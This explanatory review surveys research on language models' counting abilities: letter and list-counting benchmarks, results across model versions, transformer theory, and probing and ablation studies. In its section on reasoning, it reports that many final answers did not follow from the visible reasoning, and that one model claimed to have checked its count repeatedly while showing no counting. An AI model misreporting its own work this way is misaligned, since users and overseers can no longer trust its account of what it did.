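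*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses ten tasks in which individual characters matter for a practical reason, since few people need a chatbot to count the r's in a word. The tasks include masking private numbers, repairing text with wrong characters, drawing aligned tables and reading maps made of typed symbols. The reasoning is deliberately simple, so that most of the difficulty lies in reading and writing the characters correctly.

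The test set has 1,700 questions. The newest of the nine models is GPT-5, from August 2025, so these results also predate current products. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on seven of the measures. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the researchers allowed o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
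|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply backspaces in a typing log | 0 | 100 | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| Mask private numbers | 59 | 98 | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| Repair wrong characters | 79 | 91 | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 |
| Align a table | 21 | 36 | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 |
| Read a Sokoban puzzle map | 48 | 98 | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 |
| Find a path in a tree diagram | 27 | 97 | 93 | 99 | 72 | 90 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 34 | 94 | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 |

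The reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, did far better than GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on most tasks. Their written reasoning shows part of the method. DeepSeek-R1, for example, broke the rows of a Gomoku board into single characters before looking for five in a row. This takes many more tokens. GPT-4 used an average of 44 for a question about a Sokoban map, and GPT-5 used 891. On the Gomoku boards, the averages were 472 and 11,618.

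Cutting the reasoning short brought many of the errors back. When Hou and colleagues lowered o4-mini's reasoning setting, its accuracy on diagonal Gomoku lines fell from 97% to 42%. Its accuracy at masking private numbers fell only from 88% to 86%, so the amount of reasoning a task needs is hard to guess from its description. More reasoning isn't always better. A small 7-billion-parameter model did best on sequences of biological letters with about 2,000 reasoning tokens, and became less accurate when the researchers forced it to continue.

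Aligned tables remained difficult for every model. GPT-4 put the right content in 95% of the cells but aligned only 21% of the tables. The newer GPT-5 aligned 36% of the tables but put the right content in only 66% of the cells. In a report, a misaligned table is mostly a nuisance, but a wrong cell gives the reader false information.

Hou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to tokenization, and tokens that combine several symbols on a game board are a likely cause. But their main test has no version in which every symbol is its own token, so it cannot separate misread characters from other mistakes. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to mask 18-digit identity numbers, leaving the first six digits and the last two visible. In five cases it left at least four digits visible at the end, which Hou and colleagues class as a tokenization error. However, the same prompt told the model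 to leave the last four digits of credit card numbers visible, so GPT-4 may have applied the wrong rule.

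## Experiments on counting items in long lists

Office workers usually count whole items rather than letters, such as the clauses in a contract or the rows marked "yes", and the totals can run into the hundreds. Each item has at least one token of its own, so counting them doesn't depend on the characters within a token, but the model does have to keep an accurate total. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) points out that keeping a total is easy for a rule-based program that works through items one at a time, whereas a neural network has to learn the procedure.

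### How the Stable Counting Capacity test works

The largest set of measurements comes from *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026), which two electrical engineers at Stanford University published in May. Their test, Stable Counting Capacity, measures the longest list of identical items that a model can count within a set error. The standard list repeats the letter "a", with a comma and a space between items. The model has no tools and is instructed to return only one integer.

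The test runs as follows:

1. The program chooses a centre length L, starting at 32.
2. It draws 16 random lengths within 20% of L (for L = 32, from 26 to 38) and asks the model to count a list of each length.
3. It averages the 16 errors and divides by L. The model passes if the result is below 0.05.
4. After a pass, L doubles. After a failure, the program tries values between the longest pass and the shortest failure until the gap is small.

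The score in step 3 is the mean absolute error divided by L:

score(L) = (1/16) × Σ |answer − true count| / L

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, passed at 144 and failed at 160, so its capacity is 144. If a model fails at 32, Dai and Fan record its capacity as "under 32".

The random lengths prevent a model from passing by guessing the centre. If a model always answers L, and the true count is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8L to 1.2L, its error ranges evenly from 0 to 0.2L and averages 0.1L. Its score is therefore about 0.10, twice the limit. Dai and Fan put the chance of such a model passing by luck at about one in 4,000.

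However, a model can pass with a good estimate of the list's length rather than an exact count. At L = 32, the average error must be below 1.6 items. The allowance grows with the list, so at 2,176, the highest capacity in the study, a model could be wrong by more than 100 items on average and still qualify as "stable".

The score can also be too harsh. To pass, a model's 16 errors must total no more than 0.8L, so one very wrong answer can fail a model that counted the other 15 lists exactly. At L = 384, a single reply of "1,000" would fail it.

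### Results for 126 model variants

Dai and Fan's supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, lists the capacities of all 126 variants. Thirty failed at the smallest size, and more than half had a capacity of 44 or less. Only 14 exceeded 200, and the three above 1,000 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

These lists are tiny compared with the models' context windows. Llama 4 Maverick can take in about a million tokens, but its counting capacity was 96 items, or roughly 200 tokens. A model can therefore fail to count a list that easily fits in its context window.

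The failures were also abrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to the true count up to its limit, then jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Across all the models, 500 was the most common answer after a model lost count, and such a round number might make a reader suspicious.

Dai and Fan report that instruction-following also broke down, with 501 of 9,797 replies not consisting of a single valid number. However, the supplement shows that 305 of the 501 still contained a readable integer, which leaves 196 replies, or 2%, with no usable number. In 266 cases, the model had counted step by step or explained itself, and two Claude models produced most of these. This broke the instruction, but writing out the count is a sensible way to handle a long list.

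### The stricter test and newer models

In November 2026, Dai and Fan published a rewritten version of the paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, which covers 205 models. The new test goes through the list lengths in order, starting from one item, and marks each answer right or wrong, with no credit for near misses. A statistical fit then finds the length at which the model goes from mostly right to mostly wrong.

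The table compares the two tests for a selection of models. Where the November column has two numbers, the first is with reasoning off and the second with reasoning on.

| Model | May: average error under 5% of L | November: exact count more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 / 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 / 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 / 174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |
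| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 113 / 152 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 144 | 57 / 57 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | under 32 | 12 / at least 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 317 |
| Grok 4.6 | not tested | 226 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 179 / 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 94 / 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not tested | 46 / at least 45 |

Most of the high scores from May were lower in November. Claude Opus 4 fell from 2,176 to about 600, which means that much of its original capacity was good estimation rather than exact counting. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved, possibly because it had failed in May on a few answers that were far off. The median in November was 50 items and the maximum was 627. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free ChatGPT users get, reached about 46.

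Newer models don't always count better. The median rose from 27 items for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, but Claude Opus fell from about 620 in version 4.6 to about 157 in version 4.7. Dai and Fan note that prices stayed the same across the Opus releases they compared, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic substituted a smaller, cheaper model, but they don't establish what caused the drop. The catalogue does not include GPT-6.

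Even the stricter capacity is not a safe limit. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model correctly counted at least one list longer than the first one it got wrong, so isolated errors usually start below the capacity. The measured capacity also varies between runs. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities of 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394, and Dai and Fan advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of 20 to 30% between two models.

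Some wrong answers are harder to spot than "500" because they look like the result of a careful count. In one test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its boundary were exactly 100 too low. When asked to write its answer in words, it gave "one hundred ninety-seven" for a list of 297 items.

Bai and Mehrotra (2026), in *Count Me If You Can*, found the same general pattern in two models of about 30 billion parameters. Both counted accurately at first but failed systematically as the totals grew. Bai and Mehrotra traced the failure to changes inside the models, as Dai and Fan did with Google's Gemma 3.

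The pattern of mistakes is distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan ran a short version of the test on a reseller that advertised access to Claude, GPT and Grok models under 16 names. All eight Claude names they scanned appeared to lead to one model. The GPT and Grok names they scanned gave the same answers as a small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed both findings. A customer who paid for one of the larger models could not easily have told from an ordinary reply that a different model had produced it.

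### Changing the symbol, the separator or the mix

A model with a general procedure for counting should count a's and x's about equally well. In May, Gemma 3 counted up to 26 a's without error when commas separated them, but only up to 11 when spaces did. Replacing the a with one Chinese character raised the limit to 36, but another character left it at 26.

The November version repeats this with 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 370 with a's and commas, 96 with the Greek letter alpha and 42 with section signs between the a's. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score barely changed with the section signs, from 351 to 349. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within a model, so the differences are not simply due to some lists taking up more tokens.

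The measurement is still meaningful despite these shifts. The choice of model accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity and the choice of symbols for about 6%, and models that counted well tended to stay ahead whatever they were counting. But a capacity measured on one format is a poor guide to how far the same model will get on another, and changing commas to bullet points may change the result.

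Real lists also contain different items. Dai and Fan tested six open models on mixed lists by scattering the target among other symbols and asking for a direct answer. The models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even though the counts were well within what each could manage when every item was the same. This task is closer to counting the "yes" rows in a column of yes and no, so the result suggests that the capacities in the table are too high for such work, at least when the model answers directly.

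### Counting records, and counting while doing something else

Dai and Fan also tried a task that looks more like data processing. Each record held a two-letter key, a path of nested brackets and some irrelevant codes. A record matched if its key was the same as the code in the innermost brackets, and the model had to count the matches.

Dai and Fan tested eight OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 reached 416 matches, and the other seven failed at the smallest size, 32. One of those seven, GPT-5.2, had a capacity of 176 when counting plain a's. They interpret this as the same collapse in a harder setting. But the seven models could have failed by losing track of the total or by misjudging individual records, and the results don't show which.

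The best score is doubtful too. The program added about one non-matching record for every two matches, so the matches always made up about two-thirds of the list. The records were also numbered, so a model could have read the last number, taken two-thirds of it and passed without checking most of the records. Nothing shows that GPT-5.4 did this, but the design doesn't rule it out. Even without a shortcut, a pass at 416 allows an average error of about 20 matches.

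In another experiment, GPT-5.4 mini had to count between 32 and 96 markers while answering a question from a standard test of reasoning, coding, mathematics or general knowledge. For comparison, it also counted the markers with no other task, alongside irrelevant code of the same length, or while keeping a second count. The reasoning, coding and mathematics questions made it undercount earlier and by more than the irrelevant code did. Keeping a second count interfered less. Dai and Fan concluded that counting and problem-solving compete for the same limited internal resource.

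Their later experiments support this only weakly. In November they gave two newer models a different set of side tasks. In single runs, applying a rule to a row of digits appeared to cut counting capacity by about 30%, but the effect vanished when they ran each condition five times. The only clear drop was in Claude Sonnet 5, which counted to about 95 with no side task and to only 62 to 64 while following a chain of links from word to word. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the largest drop came from a grid puzzle, but it was too small to distinguish from the effect of a grid of similar length with the answer already printed in the prompt.

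Users who ask for a count and an analysis in the same request may get a less accurate count. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the other task.

### Why reasoning adds so little

Reasoning brought large gains in counting letters in words, but not in counting items in long lists. In May, reasoning variants often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions for a small gain or even a loss. The November comparison covers 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off. The median change from turning it on was zero, and half of the models changed by between −3 and +7 items.

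The change varied widely between models. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models, including several from DeepSeek that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning, and fell by more than a third in two. The test's cap on reply length limited some reasoning models, but when Dai and Fan quadrupled the cap for 16 of them, the median barely changed.

Models probably lose count in long lists of identical items because nothing distinguishes one item from the next. A model can match each letter in a spelled-out word with its place in the word, but in a list of 200 a's, the 57th looks exactly like the 58th, so a model that writes "57" can't check which "a" it has reached. To number the items, it has to reproduce the list, and it may stop too early or continue past the end.

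Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 247 of them the model had counted its own copy of the list rather than the list in the prompt, and in about half of those it stopped at a round total. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still needed to count the actual string. In another 140 traces, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

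In 434 of the 697, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. One model, counting a list of 37 items, wrote "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" and gave the total as 36, but showed no counting. However, some developers show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which could have left out a real check.

### Do these failures show that models can't follow rules?

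In May, Dai and Fan concluded from their results that all models are "incapable of stably executing simple learned rules." They wrote that models appear to follow rules but are actually using a limited set of internal states, much like counting on fingers.

Their own later experiments are evidence against the general form of this claim. They gave three models long procedures in which every step was different. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical items, followed a chain of about 300 links and applied 320 additions and subtractions to a running total without a mistake. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had a counting capacity of 115, worked through 320 steps of a small rule table with 97% accuracy. These procedures also use simple rules, and the models carried them out for far more steps than the number of items they could count.

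Reasoning also helped much more when the intermediate results could be written down and checked against the text. In a task about objects swapping places, turning reasoning on multiplied the number of swaps a model could track by a median of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. The November version therefore limits the claim to totals that a model can't trace to particular places in its input, and describes the link between counting and long tasks as still a hypothesis.

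*Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured how accurately models applied one rule from a list of text-replacement rules as the list grew from 1 to 128. Each doubling of the list reduced the log-odds of a correct replacement by about 0.43, which multiplies the odds by about 0.65. All else being equal, a model that was right 99% of the time with one rule would be right about 83% of the time with 128. Accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden collapse. For someone who gives a model a long style guide, this gradual loss may matter more than how many a's the model can count.

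Dai and Fan also justified the test by arguing that standard benchmarks miss what it measures. In May, capacity had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 0.36 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. These low correlations could equally mean that counting a's has little to do with answering science questions or fixing software.

The research group METR estimates how long a task AI models can complete. In November, this "time horizon" correlated with counting capacity even after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability (partial correlation 0.74 across 24 models). They found the correlation by searching through 66 benchmarks. It survived a correction for that search, but it is unclear whether knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of its time horizon. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the time horizon rose from about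 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600, so something other than better counting made the later versions better at long tasks.

The test is deliberately artificial. Its plain lists require no knowledge, the right answer is never in dispute, and researchers can generate new ones without limit. Some working documents also contain long runs of identical entries, such as a column of zeros or ticks, but contracts and bibliographies don't. Their headings or numbers could give a reasoning model the landmarks it lacks here, but they also bring problems that a row of a's avoids, such as deciding whether a sub-clause counts as a clause. None of these experiments used such documents, so a capacity of 300 doesn't guarantee that a model will count 30 clauses correctly.

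The ban on tools also limits how far the results apply, because a product that runs a correct program should count 50 or 600 items correctly. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answered "30" for one list and then added a line of Python that would have counted the items correctly, but it couldn't run the code in the test.

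## Theory and measurements inside the model: whether the count is missing or overridden

A model that gives a wrong count may never have computed the right number, or it may have computed it and then given a different one. It is impossible to tell which happened from the replies alone, and the two failures need different fixes. Theorists study what a transformer of a given size can compute. Other researchers measure what happens inside models whose parameters are public.

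### Tokens still allow a correct count

The number of r's in "strawberry" is the sum of the numbers in its tokens: 0 for "st", 1 for "raw" and 2 for "berry", which makes 3. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves this for any letter and any text whose tokens spell it out when joined together:

count in the whole text = Σ (count in each token)

Tokenization can make letter counting harder to learn, as Cosma and colleagues' training runs suggest, but it does not make it impossible. Every letter belongs to exactly one token, and a vocabulary has a finite number of tokens. So in principle a model could store the letter counts for every token, look up the ones it needs and add them, without receiving the letters separately.

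Boman ran no experiments and warns that a transformer that could store such a table may not have learned one, and that a trained model's wrong answers don't prove that the architecture is unable to count.

### Why averaging hides large counts

Attention computes an average rather than a sum, because the weights it assigns always add up to 1. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that this prevents a model with no information about position from counting. If the same list is written twice in a row, every count doubles but every average stays the same, so such a model could work out what fraction of a list is apples, but not how many apples there are.

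One distinctive token is enough to solve this problem. Suppose a list consists of a start marker followed by n identical items, and attention gives every token equal weight. The items' share of the total is then

share = n / (n + 1)

The share is different for every n, so it still encodes the count. But it rises by 0.0076 from 10 items to 11, and by only 0.0001 from 100 to 101. Near 100 items, the later parts of the model have to distinguish values that differ in the fourth decimal place, using numbers stored with limited precision.

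A model can reduce the unevenness by giving the marker more weight. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) write the share as n / (n + γ), where γ is the weight on the marker relative to one item. With γ = 10,000, the share rises by about 0.0001 for each item up to 100. Multiplying it by 10,083 and rounding then gives the right count for every list of up to 100 items. But the multiplication also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.0001 in the share changes the answer by one.

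Shaffy and colleagues analyze a simplified model with one attention layer, no MLP block and a single number as its output. They prove that to count up to L, this model needs a magnification that grows with L². Two parameter vectors can together provide this magnification if the length of each grows in proportion to L.

How much the parameter vectors must grow depends heavily on the model's design. Many models use layer normalization, which rescales their vectors to a standard length. Placing this step after attention, with a learned adjustment, lowers the required growth from L to L^(3/4). If the model chooses its answer from a set of possible numbers, much as a language model chooses a token, no parameter vector has to grow. But the model must store a separate output vector for every number, and in Shaffy and colleagues' constructions, the top-scoring number's lead over the others shrinks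 as L increases. All these results concern whether suitable parameter values exist, and training may not find them even if they do.

### How vocabulary and model size matter

Yehudai and colleagues ask what a transformer needs to count how often the last token of a list appears in that list. They give two methods, which depend on the number of dimensions in the model's vectors (d) and the number of tokens in its vocabulary (m).

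- **A histogram** works if d is at least m. Each token gets a dimension of its own, attention collects the totals, and an MLP block reads off the one it needs. If m is at least 2d, the tokens have to share dimensions and interfere with one another. For some lists of n tokens, the error is then at least proportional to √n.
- **Selective attention** works with far fewer dimensions, as long as d exceeds the logarithm of m. The model attends only to copies of the token it is counting. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and an MLP block turns 1/c back into c. The width of that block has to grow in proportion to the longest list.

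Commercial models usually have far more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions in their vectors, so they cannot use the exact histogram method.

For a transformer with any number of layers, Yehudai and colleagues prove that some list of N + 1 tokens produces an error of at least

N/2 − (H × K₁ × K₂)^T × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here T is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, and R the maximum length of a token's vector. K₁ and K₂ limit how much attention and the MLP blocks can amplify differences. The second term doesn't change for a fixed model, so the model always fails on a long enough list.

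This bound is too weak to explain the failures in real models. With 200,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if the layers amplified nothing and R were 1, the bound would not constrain lists shorter than about 670 items. Real layers do amplify, which weakens the bound further. Crowded vocabularies are also an unlikely cause of errors on a list of a's and commas, which has only two different tokens. They matter more for mixed lists.

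Yehudai and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions. Errors rose towards the level of guessing as the vocabulary grew beyond the number of dimensions, and extra layers and attention heads only delayed this. Models trained on lists of 50 tokens failed on longer lists.

Yehudai and colleagues then asked four public models of 2 to 4 billion parameters for direct answers. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training relied more on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, made far smaller errors, though these also increased with length. The researchers call the failure an inherent property of the architecture rather than a result of poor training data. Their comparison supports this only in part, because all four models are transformers, yet some count much further than others. Training therefore evidently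 affects the list length at which a model starts to fail.

### Whether each step needs a layer

A person counts by repeatedly adding one to a running total. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can update such a total only when one layer passes its result to the next, so the number of layers limits the number of updates unless the model writes out its steps. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, could make at most 126 updates.

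However, Shaffy and colleagues note that this limits only the running total, and attention can take in all the items at once. In an extreme example from *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), a logic without a counting operation needs a formula 1,000 levels deep to describe 1,000 a's, which translates into a transformer with 1,000 layers. With a counting operation, the translation needs one layer, and one layer was also enough in the experiments.

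Depth does matter when one count depends on another. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) study transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. These transformers can compute the same things as programs in C-RASP, a small language built around counting. Yang and colleagues prove that deeper programs can do things that shallower ones can't, so the same is true of the transformers. For example, a program needs one level to check whether a string contains at least three a's, while a check for at least two places by which three a's have already appeared is written with two levels.

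None of these results puts the limit at 10, 27 or 50 items. They predict that counting gets harder as lists grow, but not that a model will answer "8" for a whole range of lists.

### Letters: a readable count and a wrong answer

To look for a count inside a model, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from the model's internal activations. They run the model on many prompts, save the activation vector at one position in one layer, and train the probe to predict the correct count from it. If the probe also succeeds on new prompts, the vector contains enough information to work out the count, though the model may not use that information.

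*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies this method to the small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters) whose accuracy at counting letters was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most of the versions trained to follow instructions did little better, at around 40%.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it only on words outside its training set, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing words. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes were over 90% accurate in the early layers at counting a letter inside a single token. Accuracy stayed above 80% for the whole word when the probes read the vector at the word's last token. It was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The model therefore has much better information about the letters than its answers suggest, but some of that information doesn't reach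 the last token of the prompt.

Part of the probes' accuracy could come from word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. Length alone is unlikely to produce 80% accuracy, but a test with words of equal length would give stronger evidence.

Researchers use a technique called the logit lens to find where in the model the wrong answer appears. They take the calculation that turns the final vector into token probabilities and apply it to earlier vectors, which shows the most probable answer at each stage. In Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the last layers shifted probability towards the wrong number, and the larger and instruction-trained versions showed much the same pattern. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the second-to-last MLP block moved about 4 percentage points of probability away from the right answer, the final layer's attention another 9, and its MLP block another 8. In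 Llama 3.2 3B, the final MLP block accounted for nearly all of the shift, about 7.5 points.

The measurement does not fully support the researchers' description of these components as "negative circuits" that suppress the correct answer. They used about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, so the wrong number was bound to be ahead of the correct one by the final layer. Qwen 2.5 3B also answers "1" to almost everything, and the same late push towards "1" would presumably help it when a letter does appear once. The last layers may instead supply a default answer when the information reaching them is too weak to determine the count.

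To find out which components affect the answer, the researchers used activation patching. They copied internal activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, for example from a question about the a's in "apple" to one about the p's, and measured how much the answer shifted. No attention head specialized in carrying the letter count. Small effects were scattered over many layers, which fits a weak signal. But one attention head in Qwen's final layer made the right answer less likely. The researchers have not tested a repair, so it is unknown how many answers changing the late layers would correct.

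### Ten apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested counting with whole words instead of letters. In the main prompt, five small models were asked how many times "apple" appeared in a list containing only that word, written ten times with spaces between. Each word was one token, so tokenization could not have hidden any of them.

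| Model | Ten "apple", spaces | Ten "apple", commas | Nine "apple" and one "banana", spaces | Ten different words, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Each cell is based on a single prompt. Venkatesh ran every prompt ten times, but with a setting that always picks the most probable token, so the repeated runs had to give the same output and add no evidence.

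The models repeated the same wrong answers across lists of different lengths. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" for lists of 8 to 15 apples. The 3B model settled on "14" and gave numbers above 40 only when the list reached 35 to 40 words. Llama 3.2 1B also answered "8" for ten copies of "cat" or "X", but counted ten copies of the digit 1 correctly.

Small changes to the prompt could remove the error. In the main test, two of the three failing models answered correctly when commas were used as separators. This result is reliable only for Llama 3.2 3B, which also answered correctly with line breaks or vertical bars, and with spaces when the question began "how many". Venkatesh's results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B conflict, because no separator helped in a follow-up test.

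Venkatesh used the logit lens before and after each MLP block to find where the wrong number became the leading prediction. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number changed from 12 to 8 at the MLP block in layer 14 of 16. In the 3B model, it changed from 10 to 14 at layer 26 of 28. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP block overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

The numbers before the change don't fit that description well. In the 1B model, the leading number before layer 14 was 12 for every list length shown from 8 to 15. In the 3B model, the leading number before layer 26 was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. In most of these cases, the block replaced one wrong number with another. The claim that the model had the correct count depends on the probes.

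### Whether removing the block restores the right answer

If a late block overwrites a correct answer, switching it off should bring that answer back. This kind of test is called ablation. Venkatesh replaced the block's output with zeros and, in the 3B model, also with its average output on lists of different words. These are the resulting answers:

| Words in the list | Llama 1B, unchanged | Llama 1B, zeros | Llama 3B, zeros | Llama 3B, average |
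|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Neither model answered "10" for ten apples under any of these changes. With its block off, the 1B model gave only wrong answers, even for eight words, which it had previously counted correctly. The 3B model did better with the average, answering correctly for 8, 9 and 11 words and missing by one for 10 and 12. This improvement is hard to interpret because the average came from lists of different words. The unchanged model answered "11" when given ten such words, so the average may itself favour numbers around 11.

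The block contributes to the wrong answer, since changing it changes the output. But removing it doesn't reliably make the model answer correctly. Venkatesh accepts this for the 1B model and suggests that the tendency to answer "8" is spread over several components.

### Count or prompt length?

Venkatesh trained the probes for repeated words on only 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words. In Llama 3.2 1B, these probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer on, even though the model's answer was wrong.

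In all 13 prompts, however, the count equals the length of the list, and each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. Because a transformer has information about the position of every token, a probe could score almost perfectly by reading the prompt's length, even if the model had not counted the apples. Testing each probe on prompts it had not seen, as Venkatesh did, doesn't rule this out, because the count also matches the list's length in those prompts.

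The readings are also less exact in the other failing models. At layer 26 of Llama 3.2 3B, the probe explained about 95% of the variation. For counts from 3 to 15, that means a typical error of about 0.8 items, which is too large to tell 10 from 11 reliably.

Researchers can separate count from length by mixing the target with other items and varying the two numbers independently. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan's November paper, does this for six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes could read count and length separately, so these models have some information about the count itself. But the probes gave the exact count only 19% to 29% of the time and came within one of it 43% to 86% of the time. In three of the six models, the probe was exact less often than the model's own answer.

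A probe trained on lists of identical items also failed when Dai and Fan applied it to the mixed lists, as one would expect if it had partly learned to track length. They did not test Venkatesh's models, but their result makes the near-perfect reading from 13 prompts weak evidence that Llama 3.2 1B had counted ten apples.

### Short lists in larger models

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) used larger models and more prompts in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven models of 14 to 72 billion parameters the same 1,300 prompts, which asked them to count the items in lists of 3 to 15.

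The models made different mistakes. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of those with 11. It and three other models did much worse on odd lengths than on even ones, often giving a nearby even number. Llama 3.1 70B's errors were almost always undercounts, while OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with one of a few middling numbers. Random strings of letters and digits took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately. This rules out the simple idea that more tokens make a list harder to count, but tokenization may still play a part because the strings are also easier to tell apart.

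When a model answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the correct count is usually still present inside the model and that the error happens late. Common words are often a single token, so length may also help these probes.

They also tried to correct the errors by reversing and halving the output of one late MLP block. This fixed 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182. As with Venkatesh's ablations, changing a late block shifts the answers without reliably revealing the right one.

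### Gemma 3 at 27 items

Dai and Fan came to nearly the opposite conclusion in their May paper. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B lists of identical items, and it first miscounted at 27. They had fitted a straight line to the model's activations on lists it counted correctly, and an activation's position along that line tracked the count closely up to 26. At 27, the relationship disappeared. Beyond this point, the correct number often stopped being the model's most likely answer, even when Dai and Fan supplied the start of the reply. They inferred that the model had run out of internal states for counting.

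The fit used only the counts the model got right, so the probe's training range necessarily ended where the model made its first error. Probes often fail outside the range they were trained on, as those of Ait Hou and colleagues did. The disappearance at 27 could therefore be partly a failure of the probe.

The November paper replaced this analysis with probes of the six open models, tested on counts that were not in the training set. Within each model's range, when rounded to a whole number, the best early-layer probe reading was right 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points. Beyond the range, readings from the earliest layer probed still rose with the true count in five of the models, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per extra item. Readings from the last layer fell as the count rose. No layer gave the exact count beyond the range more than 11%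 of the time.

These probes were also trained only on lengths within the model's range, so the exact slopes may be unreliable. Still, they suggest that past its limit, a model represents larger counts only vaguely, with no exact number that later layers could override.

Dai and Fan also changed the activations to find out what the answer depends on. Moving the final token's vector along the direction that the probe reads almost never changed the answer, so the model did not use that direction to produce the count, even though the probe could read the count from it. Shifting the count at all the item positions in the middle layers moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. Past the model's limit, this shift had almost no effect.

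In another test, they transplanted the activations of the last 8 to 12 items from one list into a list of a different length, then added more items. If the model continued from the transplanted total, its answer should equal that total plus the number of new items. The answer matched exactly in 10 of 13 cases for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 for two other models. This is better evidence of a running count than a probe can give, because changing the activations changed the answer in a predicted way.

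In these models, the part of the final vector that determines the number forms late in the network, at similar depths whether the model is counting, copying a number from the prompt or looking one up. Wrong numbers should therefore appear late too. The layer where "8" takes the lead shows where the answer becomes visible, but the error may start well before the late MLP blocks.

### Whether short and long lists fail differently

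There is a good case that errors on short and long lists have different causes. Qwen 2.5 32B cannot have run out of counting states at 11 items if it does much better at 12 and 14. Its odd-length errors look like a problem in turning a count into an answer. On long lists, models fail at almost every length past a certain point, and researchers can no longer find an exact count inside them.

However, what counts as a long list depends on the model. Ten apples are a short list for Gemma 3 27B, but Llama 3.2 1B already fails at nine, so ten may be past its limit. Llama's constant answer of "8" resembles the round numbers that larger models produce when they fail to count hundreds of items.

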